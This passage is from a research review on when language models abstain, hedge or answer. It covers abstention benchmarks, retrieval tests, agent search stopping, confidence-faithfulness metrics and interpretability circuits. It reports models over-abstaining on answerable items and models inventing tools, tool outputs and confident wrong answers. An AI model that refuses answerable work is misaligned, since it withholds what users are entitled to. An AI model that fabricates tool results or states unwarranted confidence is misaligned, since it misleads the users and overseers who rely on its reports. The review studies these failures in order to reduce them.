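|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show it examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have it first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
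| Add documents that point out the problem | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Each of the three prompt changes raised abstention by at least 10 points, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and made correct replies cheaper. Adding documents helped much less, perhaps because the search engine ranked them too low to reach the models. Even with the best prompt, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. All the models tested are well behind current ones.

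### When the documents do not support an answer

Many companies build systems that retrieve documents and give them to a model along with the user's question. The model then has to detect when the documents don't settle the question. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested this by deliberately damaging the documents. They started with questions that leading models had answered correctly from the original documents, so that later failures would come from the damage.

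Language models then rewrote each question or its documents, using 176 instructions that cover six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for opinion where the documents give only facts. One rewritten item asks for a city's average income when the documents give two people's salaries. Each flaw comes in three strengths, and a model should still answer when the flaw is mild, so the test also identifies models that abstain over even slight flaws. The researchers kept a rewritten item only if every checking model approved it.

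Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on single documents, abstaining for the right reason on 73.0% of the items where it should have abstained. With several documents its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These scores understate how often models abstained, because a model also had to name the right kind of flaw. GPT-4o failed to abstain on only 4.3% of the flawed single-document items, but it often named the wrong flaw. It also abstained on more than 60% of the items it should have answered. Errors in the test may explain some of the lower scores on several documents, since a human expert rejected about 12% of a sample of those items.

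A model may also answer from memory when the documents don't support its answer, and its confidence doesn't reveal this. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects it by using software to replace each person, place and organisation in the question and documents with an invented one, shift the dates, and ask the model again. For example, if a passage names Ann Lee as the head of a company, the software might rename her Elian Voss. A model that relies on the passage will now answer "Elian Voss", which the software translates back to "Ann Lee" and counts as agreement. A model that relied on memory can no longer use the company's name to recall the answer, because that name has changed too.

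The software does this with k sets of invented names, usually three, and computes the share of answers that agree:

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi_i^{-1}(\hat{y}_i)=\hat{y}\bigr]$$

Here ŷ is the original answer, ŷ_i is the answer under the i-th set of names, and π_i⁻¹ translates ŷ_i back to the original names. The bracket is 1 if the translated answer matches the original and 0 otherwise. The system releases the original answer if s is at least 0.6, which means at least two of the three translated answers must match it.

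One test question was what position Gareth Bale, a Welsh footballer, played in his final season. According to the passage, he retired in January 2023 after spending much of his career as a winger, but it doesn't give his position in that season. The model answered "winger" all five times, so a consistency check would have accepted the answer. The software also replaced Bale's name with three invented ones. The model again answered "winger" for Elian Voss, but for Orin Vael and Casen Drel it replied that there was no information. One of the three answers matched the original, so s was 0.33 and the system abstained. The answer for Elian Voss can't have come from memory, so the passage must also have contributed to the mistake.

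On a set of questions whose documents never contain the answer, GPT-5.1 abstained 5.1% of the time by itself and 70.1% with the Twin Worlds test. A rival method that scores whether the documents are sufficient reached 70.7%, but it also made the model abstain on almost half of a set of answerable questions, compared with 0.5% for Twin Worlds. Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which both the sufficiency score and agreement between repeated answers favoured answering. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of these, and the other two methods on 11% and 9%. Selecting the questions this way put those two methods at a disadvantage, but four other methods that played no part in the selection abstained on 18% to 31%.

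The test requires four replies instead of one, which raised the average time with GPT-5.1 from 1.6 to 3.8 seconds. It suits questions about named people and places but helps little with mathematics. It also can't detect a false document. If the document names the wrong chief executive, a model that follows it will pass.

### Does reasoning help?

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that three findings about unreliable reasoning all point to the same remedy, a model that abstains when its confidence is too low. The paper reports no new experiments, so its argument depends on how well the three findings support that remedy.

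The most relevant evidence comes from *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on requests that need a particular tool, such as one for the current time in a named town, but supplied either no tool or an irrelevant one. The models should have said that they couldn't help, but many invented a tool and its output. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use tools, once with a reasoning step before each action and once without.

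| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Hallucination also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics. They conclude that reasoning, more than reinforcement learning in general, caused the rise. The table doesn't quite establish this, because the model that reasoned also learned far more about using tools and may have become more inclined to use them. The effect was much smaller in models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on. With no tool available, Qwen3-32B hallucinated on 5.1% of requests with the mode off and 8.8% with it on.

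Ravikumar's other two findings are further from the subject. One comes from a system that flags sensitive passages in a model's draft and has the model revise them. GPT-5 rewrote the passages, while smaller models cut them. Ravikumar acknowledges that this concerns withholding information for policy reasons, not missing knowledge. The other is a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, which shows that an idealised system that always answers and treats every rewording of a problem alike must give infinitely many wrong answers on some classes of problem, even in arithmetic. To avoid this, the system must be able to say, in effect, "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't claim that today's models are consistent enough for the theorem to apply to them.

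So only one of the three findings is direct evidence about language models that should have abstained. Ravikumar would give up the argument if a method without abstention fixed all the failures at once. No method could meet that condition, because one of the failures involves a request for a missing tool, and the right response is to decline, which is a form of abstention. Another of Ravikumar's conditions is easier to test. If post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark, Ravikumar would no longer hold that benchmarks have to change first.

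Other tests of reasoning found smaller effects than the drop on AbstentionBench. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of thinking improved its abstention on RefusalBench by less than one point. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests questions about a robot's surroundings, reasoning helped the smallest models slightly and made larger ones worse. On the medical questions in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reasoning made models slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to abstain. The lower abstention rate could be an improvement, since a model that gets more answers right has less reason to abstain.

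Reasoning helps more when the model uses it to examine the question or its own answer. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes models trained to judge their answers after giving them. The models were trained only on answerable mathematics problems, yet they gave low confidence to their answers to unanswerable questions, including some outside mathematics. When they withheld answers below 75% confidence, accuracy on the rest rose by 10 points. They still answered more than 80% of the questions, and the right answers they withheld made up 5% of the total.

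Models often detect early that a question has missing information or a false premise, but continue anyway. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify missing information. The models tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while people in a comparison experiment spent about as long on both. The researchers then trained small models with a reward that penalised reasoning after the model had determined whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports a similar result from training on a single unanswerable question. The trained model was no better at detecting false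 or missing premises, but it overrode what it had detected almost ten times less often.

### When should an agent stop searching?

An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions by itself, has to decide after each failed search whether to try again. Each failure makes it less likely that the source has the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does and that, if so, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

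$$q(k) = \frac{0.5}{1+2^k}$$

which gives 25%, 17%, 10% and 6% for the first four searches. If a right answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0 and a search costs 0.08, the agent should make up to three searches and then stop. If the chance that the source has the answer is only 10% to begin with, as it might be for a question with a doubtful premise, the first search has a 5% chance of success and isn't worth making.

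Some agents can also ask a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that has put a question to someone and can keep searching while it waits. A successful search saves the fee η for the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods, each of which costs w. If a search costs c, another one is worthwhile as long as

$$c < q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right)$$

In one of the paper's examples, the agent should give up after five failed searches. If asking is little trouble, it should ask at once and search while it waits.

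Real agents are bad at stopping a search that isn't working. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a limit of eight actions and a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. When asked, the agents whose judgements they recorded called the results of a failing tool useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on no more than 7% of questions. Without prompting, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in response to the evidence.

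Telling the smaller models their limit made them answer at the last moment. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models made about twice as many searches with a failing tool and got no more answers right. A reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop earlier, but often too early. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model had already answered from memory on 47% of questions. A rule in the surrounding software did work. It left answering as the only option after five useless results, and it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8% across a mix of working and failing tools.

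The experiment counted an unanswered question as wrong, so guessing could not lower the score. When the rule forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer, it got 114 of 284 questions right and 170 wrong. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero, those forced answers would average −0.20 points, and abstaining on all of them would have been better. The software should therefore make the agent stop searching but still let it abstain.

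An agent that stops without an answer can still report what it found. If a user asks where the director of a certain film was born, and the agent finds the director's name but not the birthplace, it can give the name and list the places it searched. This is more useful than a bare "I don't know" because it leaves the user with a shorter search, provided the agent marks anything it filled in from memory.

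## Does the confidence a model states match its internal confidence?

Marking the doubtful parts of a partial answer is useful only if the marks fall on the parts the model is unsure of. Similarly, a reader who sees "I think" will assume the model is less sure of that answer than of the ones it states plainly, which is correct only if the model's wording follows its internal confidence. In most experiments, the two are only weakly related. Models often state an answer plainly when they would change it on a second try, and hedge answers they would repeat.

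The link between a model's stated and internal confidence can look weaker or stronger depending on how researchers measure each one, because different methods can give very different results for the same text.

### Measuring internal confidence

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) calculates a model's internal confidence on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it gives the option letters. Suppose a model is about to answer and gives "A" a probability of 0.56, "B" 0.14, "C" 0.07 and "D" 0.03, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens that aren't options. The four options total 0.80, so the model's confidence in A is 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. This method requires only one reply from the model, but researchers need access to the probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their leading models.

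Open questions have no option letters, so researchers can average the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead. But that average partly measures how predictable the wording is.

Agreement across repeated samples works with any model. Suppose a researcher asks ten times where an obscure painter was born, and the model answers "Ghent" six times, "Bruges" three times and "Belgium" once. The share of samples with the commonest answer is 0.6. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, count contradictions instead. For an answer A and k sampled answers A_1 to A_k, they define

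$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[A \text{ contradicts } A_i\bigr]$$

"Belgium" doesn't contradict "Ghent". Only three samples do, so the confidence in "Ghent" is 0.7. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives half weight to samples that leave the matter open, which would lower the confidence to 0.65 if "Belgium" counts as one. If the user saw the reply "Bruges" instead, six samples contradict it and the confidence is 0.4 by the formula above.

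Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that would answer "Ghent" 70% of the time in the long run could easily give that answer in five of ten samples, or in nine. Both of these papers therefore use 20 samples. Agreement between samples also depends on how much randomness the software allows when it picks each token. If it always picks the most probable token, all the replies will be identical, however unsure the model is.

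### Measuring stated confidence

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number, such as a percentage or a score from 0 to 10. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models instead choose from ten phrases tied to bands of probability, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

The confidence numbers that models state tend to cluster. Terranova and colleagues found that models favoured multiples of five. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models report nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, even though their internal signals are informative. The numbers also shift with the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues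 (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask two models how confident they were in the same fixed answers. The reported confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With an answering threshold of 0.8, these shifts changed the decision about whether to answer in 4% to 9% of cases.

Most replies don't state confidence as a number, so researchers also rate how decisive the wording sounds. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would assign to a statement, judging only from the reply. A second language model usually does the rating. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues instruct this model to score a sentence with "probably" as 0.69, one with "about even" as 0.51, and a plain answer as 1.

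These ratings are another source of error. In 2024 Yona and colleagues reported that their judge generally agreed with people. But when Liu and colleagues tested the same scoring method on 300 hedged answers, its ratings correlated only 0.21 with human ones, compared with 0.67 for their own method. Gani and colleagues later reached 0.88 on short answers with a newer judge, but only 0.63 on longer texts. Their judge also gives "not enough information" a rating of 1, since it is a plain statement, while Yona and colleagues leave abstentions out, so neither score rewards a model for abstaining when it is unsure.

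### Matching the truth or matching the model

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, and faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence. The two can conflict. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, would repeat each of them nine times in ten if asked again, and gets 60 of them right. Stating 60% confidence in each answer would be calibrated but not faithful, while stating 90% would be faithful but overconfident.

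Yona and colleagues score the faithfulness of a reply R by comparing the decisiveness of each statement A in it with the model's internal confidence in that statement:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

Here 𝒜(R) is the set of statements in the reply. For example, the reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two statements. If their decisiveness is 1 and 0.5, and the model's confidence in them is 1 and 0.9, the gaps are 0 and 0.4 and the score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on when Obama was actually born. An unnecessary hedge lowers the score as much as a missing one.

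In the example with 100 answers, "60% sure" would be more useful to a user deciding whether to rely on the model. The argument for faithfulness is that it applies to each answer separately, whereas a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average accuracy.

### From calibration to faithfulness

Early work compared a model's confidence with whether its answers were correct. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models rate how likely proposed answers were to be true, a method they called P(True), and Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence on mathematics questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites both as evidence that language models can give well-calibrated confidence, and cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the evidence that post-training damages this calibration.

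If post-training makes a model's internal probabilities less reliable, its stated confidence might be a better guide. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that it was, at least for models trained on human feedback. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found token probabilities better for less common questions, and another that found agreement between samples better than stated confidence. It also shows that the best method can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

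In 2024 Yona and colleagues tested whether the confidence models express in their answers matches their internal confidence. They tested two GPT and three Gemini models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged any answer, even when its internal confidence was low. When told to hedge if unsure, the models hedged some answers, but these hedges were only weakly related to internal confidence.

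*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics and science, and again found that models mostly failed. It also showed that prompts could help more than the 2024 results suggested. Liu and colleagues' prompts, which encourage a model to reflect on its confidence and express it, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals in 83% of comparisons. Methods for improving calibration sometimes made the models less faithful.

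### How the cMFG score works

Averaging faithfulness over all of a model's answers can give a high score to a model that never hedges. Such a model's decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence. If its confidence averages 0.9, its faithfulness score is also 0.9.

Yona and colleagues therefore condition on confidence, in a score they call conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), find the average faithfulness f̄_j in each bin, and give every bin equal weight:

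$$\mathrm{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\bar{f}_j$$

A model that never hedges now gets about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, for an average of 0.5. All but two of the 40 scores in the 2024 paper were between 0.51 and 0.59. The exceptions were GPT-4 at 0.63 and Gemini Ultra at 0.70, both on PopQA with prompts that asked for hedges.

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. That is right for a model that never hedges, but a model that hedges everything equally does better. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, the definition gives

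$$\mathrm{cMFG} = 1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = \tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d)$$

where v is the internal confidence. A model that put "probably" in front of every answer, with d at about 0.7, would score 0.71, higher than any model in the 2024 paper. With "the odds are about even" every time, it would score 0.75. Such hedges carry no information, so a cMFG above 0.5 doesn't show that a model's hedges follow its confidence. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a better test, and for the two high-scoring combinations that Yona and colleagues plotted, it was weak.

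The score is also misleading for models with a narrow range of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), a paper on training models to hedge, notes that cMFG gives empty bins a score of 0.5. A perfectly faithful model whose confidence stays between 0.6 and 1 would fill only four bins and score 0.7. A revised version, cMFG*, removes this penalty by averaging only over the range of confidence that the model uses, but it also raises the score for never hedging. Over the range from 0.6 to 1, a model that never hedged would score 0.8. The conditioning was meant to make models comparable, but with cMFG* the score for never hedging again depends on the model.

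### Do hedges have stable meanings?

Readers would misunderstand a model that wrote "perhaps" when it was fairly sure and "likely" when it wasn't, but a developer could translate its hedges if the model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in May with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement between samples, across the sentences containing it.

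Within a dataset, the averages were fairly reliable. For GPT-5, they differed from the confidence of new sentences by 0.11 on average. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to 0.26. A developer who measured how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to trivia questions could not safely assume that it indicates the same confidence in mathematics.

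Different phrases also went with similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of a model's phrase averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean. For GPT-5 it was 16%, so if its phrases averaged 0.80, they would typically lie about 0.13 from that. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of any model, 0.08 within datasets and 0.12 across them, but its phrase averages were also among the closest together. When every phrase goes with nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but the choice of phrase gives readers little information about how confident the model is in a particular answer.

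Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from plain statements, which Liu and Cohan had included as one of the "phrases". Without them, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn more from whether such a model hedges at all than from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

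### Reasoning models sound less sure than they are

A reasoning model's working often includes phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which could show how confident it is at each step. In June, Gani and colleagues compared the wording of each step with three estimates of internal confidence, using seven models and five sets of difficult questions. The first estimate used token probabilities, and the second combined these with the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For the third, the researchers restarted the model at up to 20 points in each piece of reasoning, had it write ten continuations from each point, and counted how many agreed with the original step.

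Over whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the agreement between continuations. So for the same text, these models' wording follows their internal confidence moderately well by one measure and hardly at all by another. The two main models' cMFG* scores, which averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, are weak evidence either way because uninformative wording can score as highly.

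Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long worked solutions to find out what reasoning training does. The table shows results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, using the estimate based on hidden states.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
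| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The trained versions wrote far more hesitantly, while their internal confidence rose slightly. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training taught a cautious style unconnected to real uncertainty. However, part of the gap may come from the method, because the judge rates whole steps, including ones that make no claim. For example, a model can write "Let me check that", which sounds indecisive, out of habit or thoroughness when it is nearly certain.

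The prompts that worked in *MetaFaith* made almost no difference to the faithfulness of reasoning models. Hesitant reasoning didn't always score low on decisiveness. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered only 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68. All the models in this study are well behind current ones.

### Token probabilities against words and numbers

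In November, Terranova and colleagues published a multilingual comparison of token probabilities, agreement, hedges and stated percentages. They tested 23 versions of openly available models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. To turn hedges into numbers, they first asked native speakers how confident various phrases sounded, collecting about 5,000 judgements.

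Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, then hedges, with stated percentages last. Asking for a hedge also seems to make the token probabilities less well calibrated. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 when the model only had to answer, and 0.28 when it also had to express its confidence in words. Calibration was better in English than in most of the other languages.

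On open questions, the order changed. For a few mid-sized models, hedges had an ECE of 0.490 and average token probabilities had an ECE of 0.537. Neither is useful as it stands, because assigning 50% confidence to every answer would give an ECE of at most 0.5.

Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement between samples did, though they did not measure calibration. On 100 trivia questions, the confidence that two models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. Three samples allow only four levels of agreement, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. The models made only nine and eight errors, too few to rank the methods firmly, but the result shows that stated confidence can be informative.

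In Terranova and colleagues' study, instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made stated confidence better calibrated but token probabilities and agreement worse calibrated. It also made token probabilities and agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In August, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reported the opposite effect on the calibration of stated confidence. In its comparison of 30 models, instruction-tuned versions had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models.

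The prompts may explain this conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave base models two worked examples of how to report a score. Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement they found to better instruction following and more structured output. If they are right, some of that improvement reflects base models failing to give a usable report, and worked examples would help prevent such failures. The two studies also used different models and questions.

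Zhang and colleagues also compared stated scores with token probabilities. The correlation was 0.48 when they averaged each measure over every combination of model, task and prompt, but only 0.135 across individual answers. The lower figure is the relevant one for abstention, because a model has to decide whether to abstain on each question. One reason it is so low is that instruction-tuned models' stated scores and token probabilities both cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to compare.

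### Can faithful hedging replace abstention?

In their May 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that developers should aim for faithful hedges instead of trying to eliminate every error. They say models have learned more facts without getting much better at recognising which ones they lack. They put the AUROC of published confidence measures at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71 and well-calibrated confidence, a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. To cut its errors from 25 to 5, it must withhold 52% of its right answers, which leaves about 36 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 abstentions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers.

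Yona and colleagues propose defining a hallucination as a *confident* error. A model could then give all 100 answers and hedge the doubtful ones. Readers would still get the right answers, and they could treat any hedged answer as a hypothesis to check. This requires what they call metacognition, a model's ability to recognize its own uncertainty and act on it. An agent could also use this ability to decide when to search.

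They think this is achievable because it doesn't require the model to know the truth. If its internal confidence is 0.6, it only has to detect that and find words to match. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes software that can do part of this by rewriting finished answers with suitable hedges, though the hedges are only as accurate as the confidence measure they are based on.

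A hedged error can still harm the reader, however hallucination is defined. Among the 59 withheld answers in the simulation, about 39 are right and 20 wrong. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth h to the reader and a hedged wrong one does harm b. Giving all 59 is better than abstaining if 39h is greater than 20b, that is, if a hedged error does less than about twice as much harm as a hedged right answer does good. Where errors do more harm than that, the model should still withhold at least its least certain answers. Developers still have to choose between errors and abstentions, but the tradeoff is less severe if readers take hedges seriously.

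Hedging also leaves part of the decision to the reader, who usually knows more about the stakes and can look up anything marked "I think" if it matters. This is an advantage over a single confidence threshold chosen by the developer. Hedging doesn't help when software has to act on the answer. An agent must either send an email or not, so it still needs a threshold.

The feasibility argument is also weaker than it looks, because "internal confidence" can mean several different quantities. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty that holds across ways of measuring it. A developer would first have to choose a measure, and a model trained to match its token probabilities might still be unfaithful by the agreement measure. The developer would also want the measure to match how often the model is right. When Yona and colleagues describe hedging a group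 of answers at 60% confidence, they assume that 60% of those answers are right. Without that calibration, readers can learn from a faithful hedge how consistent the model is, but not how far to trust it.

### When the model is consistently wrong

Suppose a model has learned a wrong date of birth and gives it in all ten samples. Its internal confidence is 1, so it gets a perfect faithfulness score for stating the wrong date without a hedge. Adding "I think" would help the reader but lower the score. Yona and colleagues acknowledge such "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can correct them.

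These errors may be common. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. More samples would probably have revealed some disagreement, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time will give it three times in a row about half the time.

A developer who checks answers against the truth could find the subjects in which a model often gives the same wrong answer every time, and train it to hedge there. That would improve its calibration but make its stated confidence less faithful to its internal confidence. An agent that searches only when its internal confidence is low will miss these errors, because it won't look up a wrong date that it gives consistently.

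## What inside a model decides whether it answers or abstains?

When a model states a wrong date without hedging, it may have no internal sign that the date is doubtful, or it may have one that doesn't affect its reply. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They have found components that push a model towards answering, others that push it towards abstaining, and others that raise the confidence it states. Most of this work uses small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial ones.

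### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the information already at the token. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into a score for every token that could come next.

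A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers without changing the model. If h is the list at some layer, a linear probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for certain inputs, such as questions the model gets right. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%.

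A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Suppose unanswerable questions tend to be short. A probe could then predict abstention from traces of the question's length, even if length had no effect on the model's decision. To test for an effect, researchers keep the prompt the same, change the activations and see whether the reply changes. One such intervention, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction v:

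$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative α pushes the other way. Researchers can also delete a component's output or replace it with the component's output on a different prompt. If the reply changes, and random interventions of the same size don't have the same effect, the direction or component influences the reply. Very strong interventions are harder to interpret, because they can push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

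### Familiar names suppress a default "can't answer"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises the person, film, song or city in a question. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found two such features (directions with a recognisable meaning). One is active for names the model can recall facts about, such as "Michael Jordan", and the other for names it can't, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

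Boosting the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model abstain on almost all of 100 test questions. Boosting the known-name feature made it invent an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist, but lowered abstention only slightly on average. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

In a March 2025 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers described a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. They then traced which features had led to the first word of that reply.

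A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever the text was formatted as a conversation with a user. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default, strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed both groups, and the model replied "Basketball". So this model abstains unless something in the question looks familiar, and it doesn't need to detect its own ignorance to do so.

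Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it abstain about Jordan, and most effects required activations far stronger than normal. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

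The same pathway can cause a hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It abstained when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the known-name features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and substantially suppressing them made the model abstain. The model had apparently answered because the name was familiar. Familiarity is often a good guide to whether a model can answer, since a model trained on a lot of text about someone can answer many questions about them. It is a poor guide for obscure facts about famous people, and wrong answers about those facts are likely to sound plausible.

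### The commit-abstain circuit

The known-name pathway can't explain why models answer questions that nobody could answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied such questions in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026). Their test sets mixed answerable questions with ones that have no known answer or whose accompanying text lacks the necessary facts.

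They compared two scores at the moment before the reply begins. One belongs to the likeliest token that would start an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know", and the other to the likeliest token that would start anything else. The difference is the margin:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

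Every attention head and MLP block adds to the same list of numbers, so the margin is approximately the sum of their separate contributions. To find which components matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable control that scales its contribution between zero and full strength. They trained the controls twice to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, pushing every control towards full strength in one run and towards zero in the other. The circuit consists of the components whose controls stayed away from the setting they were pushed towards, a median of 5.2% of all components.

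Components that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model builds up a preference for answering and then corrects it too late and too weakly. Amplifying each group by up to three times had the expected effects, averaged over the ten models:

| Change to the model | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
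|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answering components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstaining components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

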